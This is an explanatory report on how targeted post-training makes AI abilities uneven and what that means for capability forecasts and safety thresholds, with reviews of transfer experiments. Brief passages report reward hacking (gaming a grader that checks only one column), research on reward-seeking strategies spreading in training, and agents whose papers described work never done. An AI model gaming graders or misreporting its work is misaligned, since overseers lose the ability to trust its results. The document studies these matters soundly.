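# Uneven AI capabilities from targeted post-training, and what they mean for forecasts and safety thresholds

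## How targeted post-training works and why it can make abilities uneven

Targeted post-training is extra training that a developer gives a language model in chosen fields, after the model has learned to predict text. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have most often chosen mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, and models have become extremely good at both. Researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to other fields. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress and safety rules that rely on test scores.

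### Pretraining and post-training

Before post-training comes pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text covers nearly everything people write about, so the network learns a little about nearly everything and more about the subjects that appear most often. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant.

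All training after pretraining is post-training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates two of its stages to about 2022. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2025 developers added another major stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct. According to Karpathy, this stage used computing power that developers had meant for pretraining.

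The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe. The recipe made a small change to the older method, keeping the reinforcement learning but replacing the reward model with a checking program. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that first RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts. The leading commercial models now go through many more rounds, and developers sometimes train several specialised models and merge their weights. Developers don't publish the full details, so outsiders mostly have to guess which fields a given model's post-training covered.

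### One step of RLVR

A model in training might be given a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A checking program gives 1 to each solution whose final answer is 204 and 0 to any other. (For a programming task, the checker runs the code against a set of tests.) If two of the eight are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program then changes the weights slightly, making the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Then it moves on to the next problem.

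Using the group's own average as the yardstick is the idea behind group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An older algorithm needed an extra network to estimate how well the model ought to do. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that RLVR tries to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

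Here *x* is the task, *y* is an answer from the model π<sub>θ</sub>, and *r* is the checker's verdict, 0 or 1. The second term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and β sets its weight. The formula measures drift only on the training tasks, so the penalty does not directly protect abilities on other tasks.

No one shows the model a correct solution during this procedure. The step strengthens what the model already gets right some of the time. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the checker's verdicts don't change the weights. The difficulty of the tasks therefore matters nearly as much as the checker. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a 2026 post in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several interviewees said that a useful task needs a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.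 Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1, a model trained this way, solved 79.8% of problems at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. DeepSeek's V3, which shares its pretrained base, solved 39.2%. R1 also did better on broad tests of knowledge, but the paper attributes that improvement mainly to questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. RLVR does not account for the whole difference between the two models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's training also included fine-tuning on non-reasoning examples and a final round with preference rewards for every kind of task. Even after that final round, the reported gains tended to be larger in technical subjects.

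### Why mathematics and code came first

A checker for a mathematics problem takes very little compute to run and is almost never wrong. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has worked so well in mathematics and coding. A legal memo has no answer key, so a developer could instead train a network to grade memos. But the model under training may then learn to write memos that score well without doing the job, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward accuracy and format in its early reasoning model because it had found that learned reward models were open to such hacking in large training runs, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

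Code is also harder to grade than it seems. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions can pass the same tests, though some reflect much better engineering choices. A reward based only on passing the tests doesn't favor those better solutions.

Since then developers have built many RL environments to extend the method to other kinds of work. An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and an automatic grader in which a model trains by reinforcement learning. (Some people use "environment" only for the tools and surroundings.) An environment for office work might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, a task such as building a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Another might imitate a Bloomberg terminal and have the model find five-year growth rates for a list of companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology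 research firm, reports that suppliers offer copies of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, among other products, and can combine several into one longer, more realistic task.

Developers build some environments themselves and buy others. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of something as complex as Slack. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is much less than the largest developers spend on computing power, but enough to fund training in many trades.

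Targeted post-training already extends to some unlikely fields. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers on entry-level finance and with Juilliard students on musical composition. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to lawyers willing to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). When a task has no single right answer, another language model can grade the work against a rubric. This kind of grader is easier to fool than an answer key, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said they cared most about resistance to reward hacking.

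Targeted domains, the fields on which developers deliberately spend post-training effort, include more than mathematics and code, and they keep changing. Barber and Denain found that office workflows were growing fast, while one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking". The founder of a company that builds training environments told them this may be because, although mathematics tasks are easy to make, training on them does less to improve a model's other abilities. This is one supplier's impression, which controlled experiments can test.

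### Where "jagged" comes from

The usual word for this unevenness, "jagged", predates RLVR's rise. It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which describes a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

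About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new product, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other half used figures and interviews to try to solve a business problem that the researchers had picked because they judged it beyond GPT-4. The correct answer was reached by 84% of the consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and their wrong answers were more coherently written.

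The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between these two kinds of task. Tasks that look equally hard to an experienced professional can fall on either side, and the professional can't easily tell which. The experiment shows that GPT-4 had such a boundary, but not how common the tasks it failed at were, because the researchers chose the failing task in advance. They also measured people using the model, so part of the loss came from people trusting its answers when they shouldn't have.

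Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the unevenness but did not trace it to how developers train models. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, argued that models are strongest where tasks are "verifiable", meaning that training can check the result, and where "labs care", meaning that developers have chosen to put in effort. Karpathy gave the example of a leading model of spring 2026 that could reorganise a 100,000-line program, yet would advise someone who wanted to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The same models wrote code that worked but was bloated and full of copied passages. Karpathy suggested that this was perhaps because nothing in their training rewarded elegance.

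These are an insider's anecdotes, and Karpathy presented his explanation as an attempt to make sense of a puzzle. Its two parts, verification and developers' attention, also lead to different forecasts. If verification is the main limit, the gaps will last wherever work is hard to check. If attention matters more, developers can close almost any gap they are willing to pay to close. Karpathy leaned towards the second view, arguing that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and that even writing could be judged by a panel of language models.

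Karpathy's other piece of evidence was chess. GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and Karpathy attributed this to a large amount of chess data that he recalled reading OpenAI had added. Many people had taken the improvement for a by-product of general progress. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and only games between players with an Elo rating of 1800 or more, roughly the level of a strong club player. The paper doesn't compare this with GPT-3.5's data or measure how much the games helped, so it doesn't confirm that they caused the improvement.

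Those games were in the pretraining data, and the version of GPT-4 the consultants used also came out before RLVR became a major training stage. Models had uneven abilities before anyone trained them heavily on checkable tasks. Targeted post-training can add new strengths to that uneven profile, and it can also reduce a weakness when a developer aims it there.

### From uneven models to forecasts and thresholds

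A model's capability profile is the set of its ability levels across many kinds of task. Jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile, usually judged against what people find easy or hard. Transfer is improvement on tasks in one domain caused by training in another. If transfer is strong, training a model on mathematics also makes it better at law or biology. Otherwise, the developer has to train it in each field separately, and the fields left out lag behind.

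Most measurement starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A composite index, of which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best known, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one estimate of its ability. Such an index can reflect only the work its benchmarks contain, and benchmarks cover some fields much better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in a standard US classification. It found that 208 occupations had at least modest coverage, meaning five or more test questions on some task of the job. Computing and mathematics had 29 of 36 occupations covered, healthcare practitioners 12 of 89, and education and library work 9 of 62. Coverage was also high in some less technical fields where developers have been hiring experts, with 5 of 7 occupations covered in law and 33 of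 48 in business and finance. Mercor recruits professionals to train AI models, so it gains from pointing out gaps, and its map leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered.

Forecasters use a capability trend line, a curve through the scores of successive models, to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The score may be a composite index or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Developers use a domain threshold, a level of ability in one field such as biology, cyber or AI research, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They set out their commitments to add these safeguards in documents called safety frameworks.

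A trend line based mainly on targeted domains reflects general progress only if the other domains keep pace. Similarly, a safety threshold works only if scores on its tests rise and fall with the danger. Practice on biology questions can cause a false alarm if it raises a model's score without making the model more useful to someone building a weapon. The threshold can also miss a real danger that grows through abilities the tests leave out.

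The remaining questions are whether capability trend lines overstate general progress, because developers train hardest on the kinds of task used to draw those lines, and whether safety thresholds tied to particular domains trigger at the wrong time.

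## Theory: when a trend line would overstate general progress

If a forecaster uses a trend line through mathematics and coding scores to predict AI progress in medicine or management, the size of the error depends mainly on how AI performance in those fields changes while the mathematics and coding scores improve.

### One ability or many

Scores on benchmarks of very different skills tend to rise together, and a single statistical component accounts for about half of the variation. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, offers two possible reasons. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem to have little in common. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one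 doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

AI has made both narrow and general progress. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. When developers scaled up language models, however, the models soon beat specialised programs at one language task after another with pretraining alone.

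The two worlds differ most in skills that nobody trained for. If there is one deep ability, a strong model should immediately do well on a new test of an unusual skill. In the contingent world, a skill that no developer has worked on should stay at roughly the same level while others improve. Burnham proposes checking this with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen, but points out two problems. Outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model whose training is secret. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract attention, so judging models by their well-known failures would make them look less general than they are.

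The worlds also differ in what developers must pay for. In the contingent world, they must pay for every point of improvement on every benchmark. Progress could still be broad, but only while revenue and investment keep growing fast enough to pay for it. Forecasters in that world should study developers' budgets as well as their models' scores.

An intermediate possibility is that transfer is weak but this hardly matters. Researchers call a task "in distribution" for a model when it resembles the tasks the model trained on. Burnham quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle. If Burnham is right, a model could generalise poorly and still do most paid work competently, because developers would have trained it on similar tasks.

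Developers are putting great effort into reinforcement learning. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for agents (models that use tools over many steps) now uses about a million environments. That averages more than a thousand for each of the 923 occupations in the US classification, though developers don't spread them evenly. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than pretraining, on balance. The developer Reflection pretrained its Beam model for just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500, collecting more than 100 million attempts.

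In one recent recipe that Lambert describes, the developer trains a separate specialist model for each domain and then trains a single student model to imitate all of them. DeepSeek V4 is among the models made this way. The recipe looks a lot like the contingent world, but developers may use separate specialists because they are easier to manage, so it doesn't show that skills learned in one domain are useless in another.

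### What developers' spending reveals

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asks why developers pay to train models in individual skills if those models are about to become good general learners. Models now train in environments for web browsing or financial modelling in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, this advance training is pointless; if they won't, AI that can do all human work isn't close. Patel concludes from the spending that developers expect their models to go on generalising poorly, since a developer that expected to automate AI research soon would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides first.

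Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's training to the era of expert systems, when developers paid specialists to turn their knowledge into explicit rules. Developers now pay doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers, which the model learns to imitate. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert effort suggests that models still lack some core ability to learn.

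Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. But he thinks this misses most of what a job involves. At a dinner, a biologist told him about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant can learn the task from a few corrections.

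A second reply is that buying training tasks may be profitable whatever developers believe about generalisation. Suppose that full competence with spreadsheets would bring a developer $50 million in revenue, and that training in other fields already makes the model good enough to earn 90% of that. The remaining 10% is worth $5 million, while a thousand spreadsheet tasks would cost at most about $2 million at the usual prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. The developer should buy the tasks even though transfer is excellent. The revenue figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever tasks cost less than the revenue they add. The spending therefore shows that transfer is incomplete, but it is little evidence of how incomplete. Patel's case is much stronger for skills specific to one workplace, which no supplier can package and sell.

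### Why varied training might favour general strategies

A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that training in enough varied environments might teach models to act in the world, much as pretraining gave them common sense. The resulting agent could work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation as it went along. On this view, training skills one at a time could eventually produce the general ability that Patel thinks is missing.

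A successful attempt usually involves several useful behaviors, and a plausible mechanism is that reinforcement learning strengthens all of them. In a spreadsheet task, the model might have reread the instructions before finishing and also exploited a grader that checks only the last column. Rereading helps in nearly every environment, but the grader trick helps only in this one. Suppose a developer makes 100,000 updates to the model, spread evenly across environments. With ten environments, 10,000 of those updates can strengthen the trick. With a thousand environments, only 100 can, while nearly all 100,000 can still strengthen rereading.

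*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) formalises this kind of reasoning with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. In an earlier toy model, from *Physics of RL*, a general strategy could likewise start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting probability meant that the variety of training had to increase by roughly the same factor for the strategy to dominate.

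This supports the deep world less than it first seems to. Both pieces of work are about why unwanted traits spread, and they focus mainly on one general strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and does that. Such a model would do well wherever there is a grader, including on benchmarks. A client with a vague request and no rubric might benefit much less, in which case varied training would widen the gap between performance on measured and unmeasured work. The mechanism also assumes that strengthening a strategy in one environment strengthens it in the others, which is already a form of transfer.

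### How large the error could be

A simple model helps to show how much these disagreements matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose that an index covers some domains and leaves out the rest. Ability in the measured domains rises by *G* points a year. Ability elsewhere rises by τ*G*, where τ = 0 means that the other domains stand still and τ = 1 means that they keep pace. If measured domains make up a share *m* of the work that matters, then

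$$\text{general progress} = G\,[\,m + (1-m)\,\tau\,]$$

Someone who takes the index for general progress overstates it by a factor of

$$\frac{G}{G\,[\,m + (1-m)\,\tau\,]} = \frac{1}{m + (1-m)\,\tau}$$

With *m* = 0.3 and τ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the index overstates progress by a factor of about 2.3. With τ = 0.8, the factor is only 1.16.

| Share of work measured (*m*) | τ = 0 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
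|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The deep world is the right-hand column, where the index is accurate however little it covers. The contingent world is the column for τ = 0 if developers work only on what the index measures. Newman's question is about moving down the table. Raising *m* from 0.3 to 0.6 at τ = 0.2 cuts the overstatement from 2.3 to about 1.5, although models generalise no better. So an index can start to match performance in the wider economy more closely without any improvement in transfer, if developers train on more of the economy and benchmark makers test more of it.

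The value of *m* also depends on the purpose of the forecast. Programming and running experiments are a large part of AI research but a very small part of school teaching. The same index could therefore be nearly right for forecasting when AI will automate AI research, but wrong by a factor of two or three for a forecast about teaching.

The index can also understate progress. In this model, τ covers everything that improves the unmeasured domains, including better pretraining and any post-training in fields without good benchmarks. If developers moved most of their effort into those fields, τ could exceed 1. At τ = 1.5 and *m* = 0.3, the index would show only about three-quarters of the real progress.

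Averaging is probably the model's most doubtful step, because it lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which many jobs don't allow. If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it is only 1.37 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became a bottleneck. For work of this kind, an average would be too optimistic, because the slowest skill matters more.

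### Errors in level and errors in slope

Other domains may trail the measured ones but improve just as fast, in which case the trend line overstates their level. If they improve more slowly, it overstates their rate of improvement.

If an index rises ten points a year, an unmeasured field that is ten points behind and growing at the same rate will reach any given level one year after the index does. A forecaster who knows about this lag can correct for it by adding a year. If the field instead starts even with the index but grows half as fast, the delay grows the further ahead one looks. The field takes four years to gain 20 points, two years longer than the index, and ten years to gain 50 points, five years longer than the index.

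The factors in the table describe only slope errors, so at τ = 1 the factor is 1 no matter how far behind the other domains are. Researchers can measure a lag by testing one generation of models, but to measure a difference in slope they need to test at least two generations on the same tasks, with scores that are comparable across domains.

Patel wrote that in recent years models have kept getting more impressive as fast as people expecting rapid change predict, but more useful only as fast as people expecting slow change predict. On this account, a trend line based on how impressive models are would be too steep to describe how useful they are.

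### Anthropic and Ord on skills that are hard to check

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 4 June 2026) claims instead that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The essay does concede that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, so a trend line could still overstate Claude's current general ability. But it suggests that "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and recognise dead ends, may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

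The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this the same month. In his alternative, skills that are hard to check follow a curve with a lower plateau, so progress in them might look normal for years and then level off while progress in mathematics and code continued.

The two positions are difficult to tell apart from early data. The usual formula for an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens, is

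$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (L/a - 1)\,e^{-kt}}$$

where *a* is the starting level, *k* the early growth rate and *L* the plateau. Suppose that two skills both start at 1 and share the same *k*, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 60. When the first skill reaches 10, the second is at 9.4, a difference that would easily disappear in the noise of most benchmarks. When the first reaches 50, the second is at about 38. Someone who had checked only the early years would have reported, correctly, that both skills had followed the same curve so far.

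Anthropic's essay allows that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher. It calls this outcome unlikely because the company has not yet seen the trends slow.

There is some evidence that skills that are harder to measure are keeping up, but it is limited. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks inside Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, a very fast rise of 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. A success rate also has to flatten as it approaches 100%, so we can't learn much from it about where the underlying skill will level off.

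Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

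The improvement from 51% to 64% is evidence that judgement is getting better, but it doesn't show that judgement is improving as fast as performance on tasks with automatic checks. Over roughly the past year, Claude went from making a small training program about 3 times faster to making it about 52 times faster, on a test with a fixed goal and automatic checks. Nobody knows how many percentage points of better judgement would be equivalent to that 17-fold improvement. All of this evidence comes from AI development, the field that Anthropic has most reason to train for, so it can't show whether AI is improving at the same rate in law or medicine. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting progress as steady, since it was preparing to go public when the essay appeared (Fortune, 2026).

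### The gap between verifiable and open-ended research

By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, already see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They are particularly concerned with forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Most evaluations meant to track progress towards it use verifiable tasks. If they are right, forecasts based on those evaluations are wrong about how quickly AI is getting better at AI research.

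Their own first test gave an agent the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent did the research and wrote its own papers, which the original authors then graded. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from *Nature*'s publisher, describes the test. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. Its engineering was good: it ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Some researchers thought that tighter controls around the model would have fixed part of this. Two papers are also a very small sample.

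Larger tests had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions for each follow-up. None of the 135 met all of its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from the human researchers' technique.

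These results show a large error in level as of 2026. Each comes from one round of testing, so they don't show that the chasm is growing, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. A test that requires an agent to meet every condition also hides progress, because an agent that went from meeting one condition in ten to meeting nine would still fail. Owen and Bye's percentage would rise with that improvement.

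The word "verifiable" may also draw the line between strong and weak capabilities in the wrong place. In another experiment in Anthropic's essay, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They chose and designed all the experiments themselves, but their progress was scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. The method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Having a score to aim at evidently helps, but it isn't always enough, since agents did badly on Owen and Bye's task, which also had a measurable result.

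Some evidence suggests that AI is improving fast even at choosing research directions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, though they mostly failed to come up with better questions. According to an analysis of "experimental research taste" cited in the paper, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. If that measure is sound, at least one skill that is hard to check is also improving fast.

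## Controlled experiments: does training in one domain improve others?

In a transfer experiment, researchers train each of several copies of a model on a different subject, such as mathematics or code, then test every copy on every subject. Because the copies start out identical, any differences between them come from the training or from chance. Comparing the gains outside the trained subject with the gains inside it is the closest researchers have come to measuring τ directly.

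Outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose weights developers have published. Most of the models below belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. A label such as 7B gives the number of weights in billions, and the largest model in these experiments is 72B.

### Training on mathematics alone

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested for transfer in two ways. They first compared each of 18 released models with the model its developer had started from, using 16 benchmarks that covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" work, mostly medicine, law and finance. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.9 percentage points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. Gains transferred between mathematics and code. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, and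 models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge-intensive work.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. One 7B coding model lost 23.3 points outside its domain, while the 14B version of the same model gained 24.3. The developers had also used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5B model themselves, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three domains. None made a statistically significant gain outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere, because its decline on knowledge-intensive work outweighed its improvement at code. The knowledge-intensive copy got better at mathematics but worse in its own domain, perhaps because that domain includes medicine, law and finance, which have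 so little in common.

This 1.5B model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so it may have gained any general benefit of learning to reason before the experiment began. Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not had this earlier training. That model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other domains, and both gains were statistically significant.

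Some of the starting scores are also hard to believe. One Llama model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test on which every answer is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would do far better. The model was probably answering in a form the grader didn't recognise, so changes in its score are almost no evidence of a change in its medical knowledge.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved steadily on new mathematics problems of every difficulty. The share of wrong answers *L* followed a simple law,

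$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where *C* is the computing power spent on training, *N* is the model's size and *E*(*N*) sets its starting level. For models that had only been through pretraining (base models), one fit gives *K*<sub>max</sub> = 0.152 and *N*<sub>0</sub> = 17.4 billion. With those values, ten times as much computing power removes about 10% of a 7B model's errors and about 25% of a 72B model's.

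Larger models learned mathematics much more efficiently, but their gains didn't carry over to other domains any more than smaller models' gains did. Scores on short programming tasks and university science questions stayed nearly flat at every model size. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, some of the larger models got worse as training went on, most clearly the 14B models. Each of these tests had at most 200 questions, so the experiment could have missed small gains.

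### The case for broad transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) reports much more encouraging results. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base's average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%. The model's score also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Even on four tests that need little reasoning, such as tests of instruction following, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

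The training method made a large difference. Another copy learned from the same problems by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions from a larger model. It averaged 49.8% in mathematics, nearly as high, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than fine-tuning did. They saw the same difference between the two methods among more than 20 released models.

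They summarised transfer in an index,

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

The model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 80 on other reasoning tasks and 29 on tasks that need little reasoning. These figures overstate the breadth of the improvement because they are based on relative gains, which can be very large when the starting score is low. The model's score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and without that test the 80 drops to about 15. Without a conversation test that started at 10.0%, the 29 drops to about 5. Both copies trained by imitation also reached nearly 70% on ACPBench, so almost any training in answering questions may have been enough to raise that score. The gains in science and code are more convincing.

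### Why the results disagree

How much training in one domain improves others may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a training set covering six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting what a program will do without running it. They trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they trained on, but improved little at logic, tables and simulation unless they trained on them directly.

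Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, which almost any reinforcement learning could bring out, but that they still had to learn less familiar skills. They cite earlier findings that some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the training rewards random or wrong answers. If they are right, a gain in mathematics after training on another subject is weak evidence that the other subject taught the model anything useful.

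Tan and colleagues drew their mathematics problems from Guru and used the same model family, but saw almost no transfer to code. The difference in results may be partly due to problem difficulty and training length. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with harder ones, a 7B model's score on the AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Tan and colleagues trained on this harder set. The HumanEval score had fallen sharply after about 100 training steps. Cheng and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the best average across their tests, which would hide any later decline.

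The stage of training could explain several of these results. A base model's first reinforcement learning may teach it habits that help nearly everywhere, such as working through a problem in steps and finishing with a clear answer. Later training would add skills more specific to the subject. Huan and colleagues started from a base model and found wide gains, while Hu and colleagues started from a model that could already reason and found few. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics also grew during training, then levelled off. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' base models showed little transfer either.

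### Choosing and mixing subjects

To a first approximation, a training step in domain *i* changes the loss in domain *j* (a measure of how badly the model does there) according to

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

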